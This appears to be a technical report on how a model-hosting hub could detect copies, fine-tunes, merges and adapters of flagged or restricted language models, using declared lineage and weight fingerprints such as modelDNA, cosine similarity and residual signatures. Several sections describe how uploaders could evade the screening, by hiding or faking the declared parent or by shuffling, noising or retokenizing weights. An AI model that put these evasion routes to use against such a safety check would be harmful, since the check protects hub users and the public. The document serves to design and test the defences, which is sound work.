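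If the base model has to be on the list, the hub could screen its fine-tunes with a short automated test, as with biological models, and send human reviewers only those that score higher than the base model or refuse fewer requests. At an hour per test, 640 uploads a day would require 27 machines, which a large hub could afford.

### How much of the record is missing

Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent, and estimated that over 60% of the Model Atlas was unknown, mainly because uploaders hadn't given this information. Some blank fields are correct, since a model trained from scratch has no parent to name. Nobody seems to know what share of the blanks belong to derivatives, so the trigger's miss rate is also unknown.

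The gaps also limit what researchers know about the trees. Laufer and colleagues used only declared links, so the real chains could be longer than the ones they found, and some apparently separate families may be related. Horwitz and colleagues filled in missing parents by hand for the 800 largest groups of linked models. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators $25 an hour to record where 2,875 of the most downloaded models came from, among other details, because the hub's metadata often lacked them. Since even popular models need this work, a hub can't expect complete records for new ones.

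Uploaders may name an ancestor but not the direct parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined over 800,000 Hugging Face models and found that about 60% had no model card or one with no useful information about their origins. The other cards often named only the model at the root of the family tree. From a manual check of 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the direct parent, which amounts to about a fifth of all models.

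If a card names only the root model and the hub has flagged a hacking fine-tune halfway down the tree, the trigger doesn't fire, because the card leaves out the flagged model. Naming the root is enough if the hub flagged the root itself.

Many of these omissions are probably innocent. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey in which 36% of model producers said that links from derivatives back to their parents were often missing, and the same share said that long chains of changes made lineage hard to trace. A person who downloads a merge of several fine-tunes may not know where it came from.

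When an upload doesn't declare its parent model, a hub can sometimes find the parent's name elsewhere in the model card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derivatives, nearly all fine-tunes, by removing the base-model field and having a program list the model names mentioned in the rest of the card. The list included the correct parent for 54.3% of the derivatives. The method would probably do worse on uploads whose owners left the field blank, since those owners are likely to write less in the rest of the card too.

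The configuration file sometimes identifies the parent model too. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce a chatbot's configuration file in which the entry for the model's name or path contains the identifier of a Microsoft model, DialoGPT-small. Software can write this entry without the uploader thinking about it. According to Horwitz and colleagues, merging programs also tend to list the parent models in the cards they generate. A hub might therefore improve its records more by working with the makers of fine-tuning and merging software than by reminding uploaders.

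It is harder to establish how often a declared parent is wrong. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) treats explicit declarations as the most reliable ground truth available. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool for tracing lineage from weights, and does not use declarations as ground truth because the tool is meant to check them. It relies instead on technical reports and other documents from the organisations that made the models. This seems the better choice for testing a triage rule, although it limited the test to 15 models.

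Some claims of descent are false. Bin Adil and Aamir describe Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely copied from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In 2025, an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied this. These disputes drew attention because the models were prominent, but a false parent declared for an obscure fine-tune could go unnoticed for years.

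### Leaving the field blank

An uploader can easily leave out the parent and loses little by doing so, mainly visibility to people browsing the parent's derivatives. Falsely naming a harmless parent is just as easy. The hub could catch careless false claims by comparing the two models' dimensions and upload dates. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of declared pairs, so a declared parent uploaded after its child is worth checking. But a false parent from the same model family could pass both checks, and the hub would then have to compare the weights.

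The trigger would also give uploaders a reason not to name the flagged model. Suppose 40% of its fine-tunes name it, directly or through a chain of parents, so the trigger misses 60%. If half of those uploaders stop naming it once they learn about the rule, the miss rate rises to 80%. Uploaders of the remaining 20% then wait for review because they documented their work, while people who hide the same parent publish immediately.

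Making the field compulsory would do nothing for the millions of models already online, and Horwitz and colleagues think that forcing developers to document their models is "doomed to fail". Uploaders might ignore a compulsory field, as some may already ignore licences. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, often a more permissive one, even where the parent's terms may not have allowed the change.

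Still, if the hub required uploaders to name a parent model or select "trained from scratch", it would have a claim to check. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports an inconsistency only when an explicit claim conflicts with strong evidence from the weights, and it treats an undeclared parent as missing information. A hub could likewise penalise false answers but not blanks left before the answer was required.

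The hub could also give uploaders a reason to declare parents honestly, since those who documented their work would usually publish sooner. If an uploader names the parent of a quantised copy, the hub has to compare the copy with only one model and can apply the existing verdict within minutes. An upload without a declared parent would wait while the hub compared it with every model on the flagged list.

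## Detecting copies and fine-tunes from the weights

The weights of a copy or fine-tune are very close to those of its parent, so a hub can look for flagged ancestors by comparing weights, even if the base-model field is blank or wrong. The comparisons that need the least compute find only exact copies. Finding fine-tunes takes more work, though a program needs only a small sample of the weights.

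### File hashes and stored chunks

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and different files practically never do. The hub can keep the hashes of all flagged models and look up each new file's hash in that list, which takes almost no time. A match means the upload is an exact copy, so the hub can immediately give it the flagged model's verdict.

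*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) notes that a hash stops matching after any change to the weights. Editing the free text in a safetensors header also changes the file's hash, even though the weights stay the same. The hub can avoid this by hashing each tensor's data separately, which also finds copies whose uploader renamed the tensors or split them among files differently. But saving a model at lower precision changes nearly every tensor, and so does most fine-tuning.

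Storage systems for large files often cut them into chunks and keep only one copy of each distinct chunk. A hub that stores files this way already has a record of which chunks an upload shares with older files. Most chunks will match if somebody trained only the last few layers of a flagged model, but hardly any will if the training touched every layer, because a 64-kilobyte chunk holds 32,768 weights at two bytes each, and changing one of them makes it a different chunk.

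Unrelated models can share chunks too. GPT-2 files, for example, contain a fixed grid of values that is the same in every GPT-2 model, including those trained from scratch. The hub should ignore chunks that appear in many unrelated models.

### Why fine-tuning leaves a trace

A new model's weights start as random numbers, which training adjusts in many small steps. Two developers who start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if their models behave alike. A fine-tune starts from its parent's trained weights and is usually trained on far less data, so its weights barely change.

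Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested whether similarity between models' weights comes from their random starting weights or their training data. They trained four 291-million-parameter models using two random starts and two text datasets. Models with the same start had clearly related weights even when trained on different text, while those with different starts showed no significant relation even when trained on the same text. So two virology models from separate laboratories shouldn't match just because they share a subject.

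Zhang and Goldstein explain this by pointing out that many arrangements of the same weights produce the same outputs. Training makes changes that reduce the model's errors, and switching to an equivalent arrangement doesn't reduce them, so a model tends to keep the arrangement it started with. The argument is exact only for an idealised kind of training, but they report strong matches even after developers had trained a model on trillions of additional tokens.

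A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. The program lists the weights of each model in the same order and calculates:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in list a. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a model had only three weights, (3, −1, 2), and fine-tuning changed them to (3.1, −0.9, 2). Multiplying each original weight by its fine-tuned value and adding the products gives 9.3 + 0.9 + 4 = 14.2. The two weight vectors have lengths 3.742 and 3.797, so their cosine similarity is 14.2 / 14.208, or 0.9994. For the original and an unrelated model with weights (−1, 2, 3), the sum is −3 − 2 + 6 = 1 and both lengths are 3.742, so the cosine similarity is 1/14, or 0.07.

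With only three weights, two unrelated models could easily have a high cosine by chance. The typical size of a chance cosine is about 1/√n for n independent weights that scatter around zero, or about 0.0014 for half a million weights.

Real fine-tunes score near the top of the similarity scale. Chen, Shang and Liu (*Who Built This Model?*, 2026) compared several Qwen and Llama base models with the chat and reasoning versions that the same companies made from them. Every pair scored between 0.997 and 1 on four measures of weight similarity.

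### How modelDNA compares two models

modelDNA, the tool that Bin Adil and Aamir built to check declared parents, turns these comparisons into a routine scan. It works as follows:

1. The program reads the headers of the weight files and translates each developer's tensor names into common roles, such as the query tensor of a given layer.
2. It picks 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large tensor. The positions depend only on a fixed seed and on the tensor's role, layer and size, so the program samples any two models of the same shape in the same places.
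3. It downloads those blocks and little else. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this means 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.
4. It calculates four kinds of signal and stores them as a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes.
5. It compares the fingerprint with those of known models, 37 in the published version, and gives each possible parent a probability.

| Signal | What the program records | What it survives |
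|---|---|---|
| Per-layer spread | How widely the weights scatter in each layer (their standard deviation) | Fine-tuning and long further training |
| Norm vectors | Short lists of numbers that rescale the data between layers, and similar small tensors | Heavy training |
| Sampled cosines | The sampled weights themselves | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| Singular values | The 32 largest factors by which a tensor stretches its input, for some layers | Reordering or rotating the weights |

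Bin Adil and Aamir say that comparing sampled cosines is the decisive test that takes the fewest resources when nobody has tried to hide a model's origin. The test also works on quantised copies in the GGUF format, because the program converts the sampled blocks back to ordinary numbers. It read 149 megabytes of a 4.4-gigabyte copy of Mistral-7B and found a cosine of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

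The program turns the four signals into a probability with a logistic model:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃ + β₄s₄

Each s is the average similarity on one signal, and the β values are weights that Bin Adil and Aamir fitted on artificial examples. None of β₁ to β₄ can be negative, so more similarity never lowers the probability. If the program can't calculate a signal, it fills in the average for unrelated models. This lowers the score of a true descendant, though Bin Adil and Aamir consider it neutral. It is less suitable for a hub than for a tool whose makers worry more about making a false accusation than about missing a descendant.

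A probability of 0.90 or more counts as a match. Between 0.50 and 0.90, the program abstains and describes the evidence as suggestive. It can also report that it had too little evidence, and it can estimate the proportions of a merge. A hub should have someone check an upload again when the program abstains, because otherwise the models that are hardest to identify would go through without review.

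### What the test supports

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 models from Hugging Face and eight possible parents. They scored 13 true parent-child pairs and 107 pairs of models from different families, which they call hard negatives. The program made no errors. The lowest score for a true pair was 0.943, for Google's gemma-2b-it and its base model, and the highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.660. The program also ranked the correct parent first in all 13 cases.

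The paper describes the range between 0.50 and 0.90 as empty on this data, but its highest-scoring unrelated pair falls in that range. The program would therefore have labeled at least one unrelated pair "suggestive", which would be a false alarm if a hub sent every suggestive result to a person.

With no false alarms in 107 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3% by the rule of three, or about 88 false alarms a day at 3,140 daily uploads. The trials also weren't independent, because the same few models appear in many of the pairs. With 13 successes out of 13, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 20%.

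A hub also has to compare each upload with every model on its flagged list. With 100 flagged models, an upload has 100 chances of a false match. To keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1% per upload, the hub would need a rate of about 0.001% per comparison, and demonstrating that rate would take about 300,000 unrelated pairs without an error. The hub could make fewer comparisons by skipping pairs whose shapes differ too much, as long as it handles changed layer counts separately.

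The program's perfect score understates how much its mistakes about the type of derivative matter for triage. It labelled Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tune of Llama 2, as a quantised copy because its cosine similarity with the parent was 0.9998. Under the inheritance rule for declared derivatives, this fine-tune would have skipped review. Rounding to four bits per weight or fewer changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the sampled cosines can't distinguish the two.

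To settle such cases, the hub could quantise the parent itself with the same software and settings and compare the result with the upload. The two files should be identical or nearly so. If the hub can't reproduce the upload, it should treat it as a fine-tune. For models at full precision, Chen and colleagues offer a more sensitive measure, which compares the main directions of each tensor and looks at the ones that moved most. As they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of a dataset, this score fell from 0.976 to 0.889, while the ordinary measures stayed at 0.998 or above.

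### The cost of scanning every upload

Bin Adil and Aamir report that fingerprinting a 7-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes. At that rate, 3,140 uploads a day would take roughly 105 machine-hours, so five machines running around the clock could keep up. They would read between 310 and 940 gigabytes a day and wouldn't need graphics chips.

This estimate assumes that the average upload takes as long to check as a 7-billion-parameter language model in a format the program can read. Many uploads are smaller, and a few are far larger. The two-minute figure assumes an ordinary internet connection, and a hub reading from its own storage should be faster. But the estimate leaves out new weights in old repositories and the time people spend on unclear results. Even if the true figure were five times higher, a large hub could handle the work.

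Fingerprinting the 2.94 million existing public repositories that Erfan and colleagues counted would take one machine about 11 years at two minutes per repository, or 100 machines about six weeks. The fingerprints would fill about 4.4 terabytes. Once they were stored, a hub that flags a model could search its whole collection for undeclared descendants the same day, without rereading any weights.

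### Telling descendants from other relatives

Suppose a hub has flagged a Qwen model fine-tuned for hacking. Every harmless fine-tune of the same Qwen model will also match it closely, because they all start from the same weights. By the earlier estimate, there could be about 640 uploads of Qwen derivatives a day, and a rule that flagged every close match could send a large share of them to review.

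Most similarity scores are also symmetric, so they don't show which of two models came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) determines the order using a third model from the same family, called a witness. The method starts from one of the two models and measures the angle between the change in weights that leads to the other model and the change that leads to the witness.

A reviewer can tell a parent from its fine-tunes by comparing the cosine between the directions from each model to the other two. The model with the lower cosine is the parent. Suppose the parent is at (0, 0) and two fine-tunes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the fine-tunes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. The directions from the first fine-tune to the parent and the other fine-tune are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. In the language models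 that Li and colleagues studied, the cosine averaged 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child.

Li and colleagues tested 176 language models in 16 families. The method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions with one witness and 99.4% with every available witness. Two older methods, which rely on the overall size of the weights or on how many extreme values they contain, scored 77% and 74%. Li and colleagues took the true relations mostly from what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, so some labels may be wrong. They didn't test tampered models.

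The method was worse at telling parent-child pairs from siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4% (the average of its accuracy on each kind of pair). If it were equally accurate on both kinds, it would mistake about 110 of 640 harmless Qwen siblings a day for a parent or child of the flagged fine-tune.

When the hub knows the base model, it could probably make a more direct comparison by subtracting the base weights from both the flagged fine-tune and the upload, then taking the cosine of the two changes. Siblings have changed in almost unrelated directions, which is why the average seen from the parent is so low. A descendant of the flagged fine-tune has that model's change plus its own. If the inherited change and the descendant's own change are equally large and unrelated, the cosine is 0.71.

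modelDNA's stored samples would be enough for this calculation, since subtraction works on a sample as well as on the whole model. The hub would first have to measure how often siblings score high by chance, because fine-tunes trained on overlapping data can move in similar directions. In a heavily quantised copy, rounding errors could also hide a small change.

### The Pangu dispute

The accusation that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE from a Qwen model rested mainly on a comparison of weights. According to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei released the model on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, the anonymous accusers, calling themselves HonestAGI, claimed in a paper posted on GitHub that Huawei had turned Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture of experts and trained it further.

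*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the per-layer spread that modelDNA later adopted. For each layer, the method calculates the standard deviation of the weights in four attention tensors, which gives four curves running from the first layer to the last. It then compares two models by the correlation between their matching curves, which measures how closely they rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927.

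Unrelated models often score well above zero on this measure, so a score of 0.927 is less conclusive than it may seem. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other, so curves from independent models often have similar shapes. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, while pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The Pangu result still stood out as unusually high, but twelve models make only 66 pairs, far too few to show how often independent models exceed 0.9.

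Later studies give the measure mixed support. Zhang and Goldstein ran it on LeaFBench, a public set of related and unrelated models, and it identified 99.2% of the related models at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Chen and colleagues found that scores for independently trained models overlapped heavily with scores for models of different sizes from one series. A cutoff of 0.92 didn't separate the two groups, but Chen and colleagues had rescaled the scores, so that cutoff isn't directly comparable with 0.927. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu Pro MoE as a model of unclear origin.

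Huawei's research lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the business site TMTPost. Yicai reports that Huawei said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. A copyright notice is evidence of shared code, which open licences allow, but it is little evidence of whether the weights were copied. The Decoder reports that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

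The dispute is a good reason to put the scores of unrelated models next to every result, as modelDNA does. Bin Adil and Aamir also describe matching weights as "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model. A hub can be less strict when it is only deciding what to review, because a false match then makes an innocent uploader wait a little longer. It should use a much higher threshold and confirm the match with a second method before it publicly says that somebody copied a model.

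### Where the comparison fails

Adding or removing layers breaks any comparison that pairs layers by number. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, has 48 layers, made by stacking the first 24 and the last 24 layers of the 32-layer Mistral-7B. modelDNA noted the different layer counts and reported no match. Yoon and colleagues stretch the shorter curve to the length of the longer one, which doesn't suit a model that repeats 16 layers in the middle. The best method is Zhang and Goldstein's, which compared every layer of SOLAR with every layer of Mistral and recovered the exact stacking order. That takes 1,536 comparisons for each type of tensor, so a hub might run it only when the quick scan finds mismatched layer counts.

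modelDNA doesn't unpack GPTQ or AWQ, two common formats for four-bit weights, and it doesn't read PyTorch's older .bin files. In its one GPTQ test, it abstained but still ranked the true parent first on the signals it could calculate. A hub could close this programming gap by converting such files in an isolated environment before scanning them. Until then, the hub should record these uploads as unscanned.

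Heavy retraining weakens the trace of the base model but doesn't necessarily erase it. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further on a large amount of code. On Thakur and Khoury's measure, the chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.995 against its base, and CodeLlama only 0.336. But seven independently trained models of the same shape all scored within 0.0005 of zero, so CodeLlama still stood out. Yoon and colleagues claim that their measure still works after training on 13 trillion tokens, but their example, Pangu, supports this only if their accusation about it is true.

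Replacing the tokenizer removes another point of comparison. Zhang and Goldstein threw away the embedding table of a small Qwen model, the tensor that turns tokens into numbers, and trained the model with a different tokenizer. They then looked for the rotation that best lines up the old and new tables on the tokens they share, and measured how closely it resembles a plain reordering of the columns. For tables with n columns, this agreement, c, can be at most n. The chance of reaching it with unrelated models is roughly:

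p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for all possible reorderings. With 896 columns, c must exceed about 102 for the result to be meaningful. After 1.64 billion tokens of retraining, c was 94.5, so the test failed. After 3.28 billion, c was 179.6 and p fell to about 10^−4,750. The new table took on the arrangement of the inherited layers because it was trained to work with them. Early in retraining, when the test fails, a hub could compare those layers directly. A tiny p rules out chance, but it doesn't show which model was copied from the other.

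Copies are hardest to detect when someone has changed the weights without changing what the model does. A model's hidden units have no natural order, so shuffling them together with their connections leaves the outputs identical. In the example with three weights, reordering (3, −1, 2) to (2, 3, −1) lowers the cosine similarity with the original from 1 to 0.07, the same as for the unrelated model.

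Thakur and Khoury's centred residual signature still works when somebody reorders a model's hidden units. It relies on the residual design of modern language models, in which each block adds a correction to the data passing through it. One tensor leads into the block's hidden units and another leads out. Multiplying the two gives a table, M, that is the same whatever order the hidden units are in. Suppose one input reaches three hidden units through the weights (3, −1, 2), and they feed one output through (1, 4, 2). The entry in M for that input and output is 3 − 4 + 4 = 3. If somebody shuffles both lists in the same way, to (2, 3, −1) and (2, 1, 4), the entry is 4 + 3 − 4, which is still 3.

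Training gives all such models a similar pattern along the diagonal of M, whoever their parents are. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average of the diagonal entries from each of them:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the model's width, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They take the cosine between the remainders R of each pair of matching blocks and average it over the model.

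The researchers shuffled the hidden units in fine-tunes from four model families. Their score changed by less than one ten-millionth, while ordinary weight cosine fell by more than 93%. On small GPT-2 models, descendants scored at least 0.855, the lowest being a model with 70% of its weights removed, while unrelated and distilled models scored at most 0.004. Singular values, modelDNA's own defence against rewrites, did much worse in this study. They separated related from unrelated GPT-2 models only moderately well and failed completely when the researchers rescaled the hidden units of small test networks.

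The method requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, and the score doesn't show which model was derived from the other. The threshold has to be set using independently trained models of the same shape, which are scarce. Thakur and Khoury found seven for Llama 2, so the formal guarantee is only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 8, even though the scores were far apart.

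Disguising a model more thoroughly tends to damage it. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to the embedding tables of two small models. When the noise was as large as the weights, the cosine fell to 0.71, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test also dropped from over 50% to about 26%, close to guessing. Their own method still matched both models almost perfectly. Thakur and Khoury tried to train a small network so that it would no longer match their signature. Reaching the threshold reduced the network's performance by 1.5%, and getting reliably below it reduced performance by 12%. They warn that other attacks or larger models might give different results.

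Researchers have published attacks that defeat fingerprints once thought robust, so a scan that finds no match doesn't prove that a model is unrelated. A weight scan also can't detect distillation when the distilled model shares no weights with its teacher.

If the ordinary cosine is near zero but the residual signature is high, somebody has probably rearranged the weights. This can be innocent, since the standard GGUF converter reorders some attention weights in Llama models, and modelDNA has to reverse that before comparing. If a hub has ruled out such conversions, it should send the upload to a person.

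### Fingerprints of restricted models

All of these comparisons need a fingerprint of the flagged model. The hub can take one itself from any model it hosts, even behind an access gate, and it should take and keep one before removing a model. If a restricted model was never on the hub, such as one stolen from a company's servers, the hub can't recognise its derivatives unless the owner supplies a fingerprint, ideally before any leak.

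A modelDNA fingerprint is about one ten-thousandth the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, so nobody could rebuild the model from it. But it reveals the number of layers and the dimensions of the tensors, which many companies keep secret, and it could reveal that a company built its model on somebody else's. Anyone who obtained the fingerprint could also check whether a disguised copy of the model still matched before uploading the copy, so the hub would have to guard its list of fingerprints.

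Owners could reveal less by sending only the per-layer spread, which is a few hundred numbers, but the Pangu dispute shows that this is weak evidence on its own. The full residual signature protects better against rewrites but reveals more. For a model the size of Llama-2-7B, it has 4,096 × 4,096 numbers for each of 32 blocks, or about 537 million. Few owners would hand that over unless somebody found a way to shorten it.

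In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead propose that a trusted authority compare the models. An owner who suspects a copy submits the original model and supporting evidence, such as its starting weights. They designed this for disputes over single models, but the authority could also check a hub's uploads every day. Since most uploads are public, the owner could even check them directly.

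| Who compares | What the owner reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The hub, with a fingerprint from the owner | The architecture and a small sample of weights | The hub can't tell whose model the fingerprint describes |
| A trusted authority that holds the weights | Everything, but only to the authority | Thieves have one more place to steal from |
| The owner, using the hub's public files | Nothing about the model, except which uploads match | The hub has to trust the owner's reports |

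A closed company would probably accept only the last arrangement at first for its most valuable model. The hub could ask for proof and involve an authority only when the company reports a match.

Shang and colleagues also consider false claims that an unrelated model descends from the claimant's. A company could submit the fingerprint of a popular open model as that of a restricted one, and so send a competitor's whole model family to review. The hub can guard against this by comparing each new fingerprint with its existing collection before using it. If the fingerprint of a supposedly secret model matches thousands of public models that appeared years earlier, the hub should ask the owner to explain before it delays any uploads.

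## Detecting merges and adapters

A merge resembles several parents, so a hub that has stored fingerprints of the likely parents can often work out which ones went into it. An adapter file contains none of its parent's weights, so the hub first has to find out which base model the file belongs to.

### How merging works

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the formula:

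θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ, where α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

Each θ is the full list of one parent's weights, and each α is that parent's share.

Another common method works with task vectors. A task vector, τ, is the difference between a fine-tune and its base, τ = θ_fine-tune − θ_base. The merging program adds several of them to the base:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

The λ values set how strongly each fine-tune counts, and they don't have to add up to one. People use a negative λ to subtract a fine-tune's changes, for example to make a model less toxic.

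The table merges two fine-tunes of a model with three weights, taking 60% from A and 40% from B.

| | Weights | Difference from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, −1, 2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Fine-tune A | (3.1, −0.9, 2) | (0.1, 0.1, 0) |
| Fine-tune B | (3, −1, 2.2) | (0, 0, 0.2) |
| Merge | (3.06, −0.94, 2.08) | (0.06, 0.06, 0.08) |

Averaging the weights gives 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.06 for the first weight. Adding 60% of A's task vector and 40% of B's to the base gives the same result, because here the two λ values add up to one.

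Merging needs no training, so it takes little compute even for very large models. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) merged two 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models by going through their 91,991 tensors one at a time.

A merge's parent models normally have to share a base model. Models trained from different random starts keep their hidden units in different orders, so averaging them combines unrelated weights. Song and Zheng call a shared starting point perhaps the most critical condition for a successful merge. A hub can therefore expect most working merges to combine models with the same base.

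### Recovering the recipe

modelDNA, the fingerprinting tool from the previous section, samples the same positions in every model of the same shape. The sampled weights of a merge are therefore nearly the same mixture of its parents' samples. If y is the merge's list of samples and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are those of the base and the possible parents, then:

y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

The shares have to add up to one, so the base's share, α₀, is one minus all the others. Substituting this and writing β for the remaining shares gives the equation that Bin Adil and Aamir fit:

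y − x₀ ≈ Σβᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

The program chooses the β values that minimize the squared error. In the example, 0.6 × (0.1, 0.1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 0, 0.2) equals (0.06, 0.06, 0.08), so the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the base's share is zero.

Without the sum-to-one rule, small errors can distort the fit because the parents are almost identical. Fine-tunes A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.998, and real parents typically score above 0.99. Suppose a small error changes the merge's first two weights to 3.08 and −0.96. An unconstrained fit then gives A 0.50, B 0.30 and the base 0.21, because it scales everything up by 1% and shifts the shares to compensate. The constraint prevents this scaling, so the constrained fit still returns 0.6 and 0.4. Other errors would disturb both fits, but the constraint makes the program compare the parents' changes instead of the large block of weights they share.

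Those changes usually point in unrelated directions, which makes them easy to separate. Li and colleagues made 1,542 comparisons between fine-tunes of the same base and found a median cosine of 0.0006 between their changes. Exceptions included three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B whose changes had cosines of at least 0.9999 with one another. No method could determine how much each of those three contributed to a merge. modelDNA warns the user when two parents' changes correlate above 0.95.

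The equation is exact for averages and task vectors, and nearly exact for slerp, a popular method that moves from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. For two parents with a cosine of 0.99, the midpoint of the arc weights each at 0.501 instead of 0.5. The equation fits TIES and DARE less closely, because TIES drops small changes and settles conflicts between parents by a kind of vote, and DARE drops changes at random. Bin Adil and Aamir expect both to increase the leftover error without biasing the shares.

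### Three merges with known recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three models with known ancestry, using only fingerprints.

| Model | Known origin | Recovered shares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | Two Mistral fine-tunes, in proportions that vary by layer | 0.644 and 0.356 | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | Three fine-tunes, 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | Ambiguous |
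| AlphaMonarch-7B | A descendant of Monarch-7B | 1.000 for Monarch-7B, about 0 for two decoys | Single parent |

NeuralPipe's maker had published two curves showing how the mix of the parent models changes across the 32 layers, one for the attention tensors and one for the MLP tensors (the other main part of each layer). The program recovered the attention curve with a correlation of 0.999 and the MLP curve with a correlation of 0.970. The main MLP error was in the first layer, where the parents are too similar for any fit to tell them apart.

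For Monarch-7B, the program came within 0.011 of every published share but still declined to call the model a merge. Its verdict depends on how much better a mixture explains the model than the best single parent does:

gain = 1 − (error left by the mixture) / (error left by the best single parent)

An exact merge scores near 1, and a merge fine-tuned afterwards scores about 0.4. An unmerged sibling of one of the candidates still scores about 0.25, because adding a second parent to the fit always explains a little more by chance. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore require a gain of at least 0.30. NeuralPipe scored 0.78, but Monarch-7B scored only 0.219. Monarch-7B's maker had used DARE, which added noise about as large as the changes, and the changes in two of its parents correlated at 0.987.

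A threshold of 0.20 would have caught Monarch-7B, but it would also have labelled ordinary siblings as merges. Such mislabelling matters less for a triage rule that treats fine-tunes and merges alike than for a tool that publishes its verdicts, since both kinds of model need review if they descend from a flagged model. The hub mainly has to determine whether the flagged model contributed, and the share is more useful for that than the verdict.

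Three models are too few to estimate an error rate, though. The test also included no merge in which one parent contributed only a small share, which would be the hardest kind for a hub to detect.

### Finding the flagged parent

The fit requires a list of candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left AlphaMonarch-7B's true parent off the list, the program gave one of the model's grandparents a share of 0.44. The resulting recipe is wrong, but it would still be useful for triage, because a flagged grandparent is also a reason for review.

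A hub also can't rely on modelDNA's ordinary scan to decide when to run the fit. The scan reports a likely merge only if the model matches parents from two different families, but most merges combine fine-tunes of one base. AlphaMonarch-7B's ancestors were all Mistral fine-tunes, so the scan identified only the family. Comparing whole weights pair by pair can show that a merge is related to each parent, but not in what proportions the parents were combined. *AttnDiff* (2026), for example, reports weight cosines of 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989 between a merge and its three parents. Li and colleagues' method usually places a merge correctly as a descendant of the family's base, but it doesn't identify which models were merged.

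Trying every pair of possible parents would be far too slow, since the Mistral-7B family alone has about 153 million pairs. But the hub only needs to look for flagged models, and it could do so one at a time. If the parents' changes are nearly unrelated, the share of a flagged parent F is approximately:

share of F ≈ (y − x₀) · (x_F − x₀) / |x_F − x₀|²

In the small example, A's share is 0.012 / 0.02 = 0.6, and the calculation doesn't use B. If a flagged parent with a share of only 10% were merged with one other fine-tune that had changed by the same amount, the cosine between the merge's change and the flagged parent's change would still be about 0.11, far above the usual 0.0006. Nobody seems to have tested this shortcut on real merges. It would overestimate the share if a harmless parent had changes similar to the flagged model's, so the hub should run the full fit on any match.

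Neither calculation suits merges that change the number of layers, and modelDNA rejects them. The slower layer-by-layer comparison that Zhang and Goldstein used on SOLAR can handle some of them. Comparing outputs doesn't require matching layers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports recognising 64 of 70 merged variants of Llama-3-8B from Hugging Face by their answers, but this method identifies the common base, not the fine-tunes that went into each merge.

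### How large a share should trigger review

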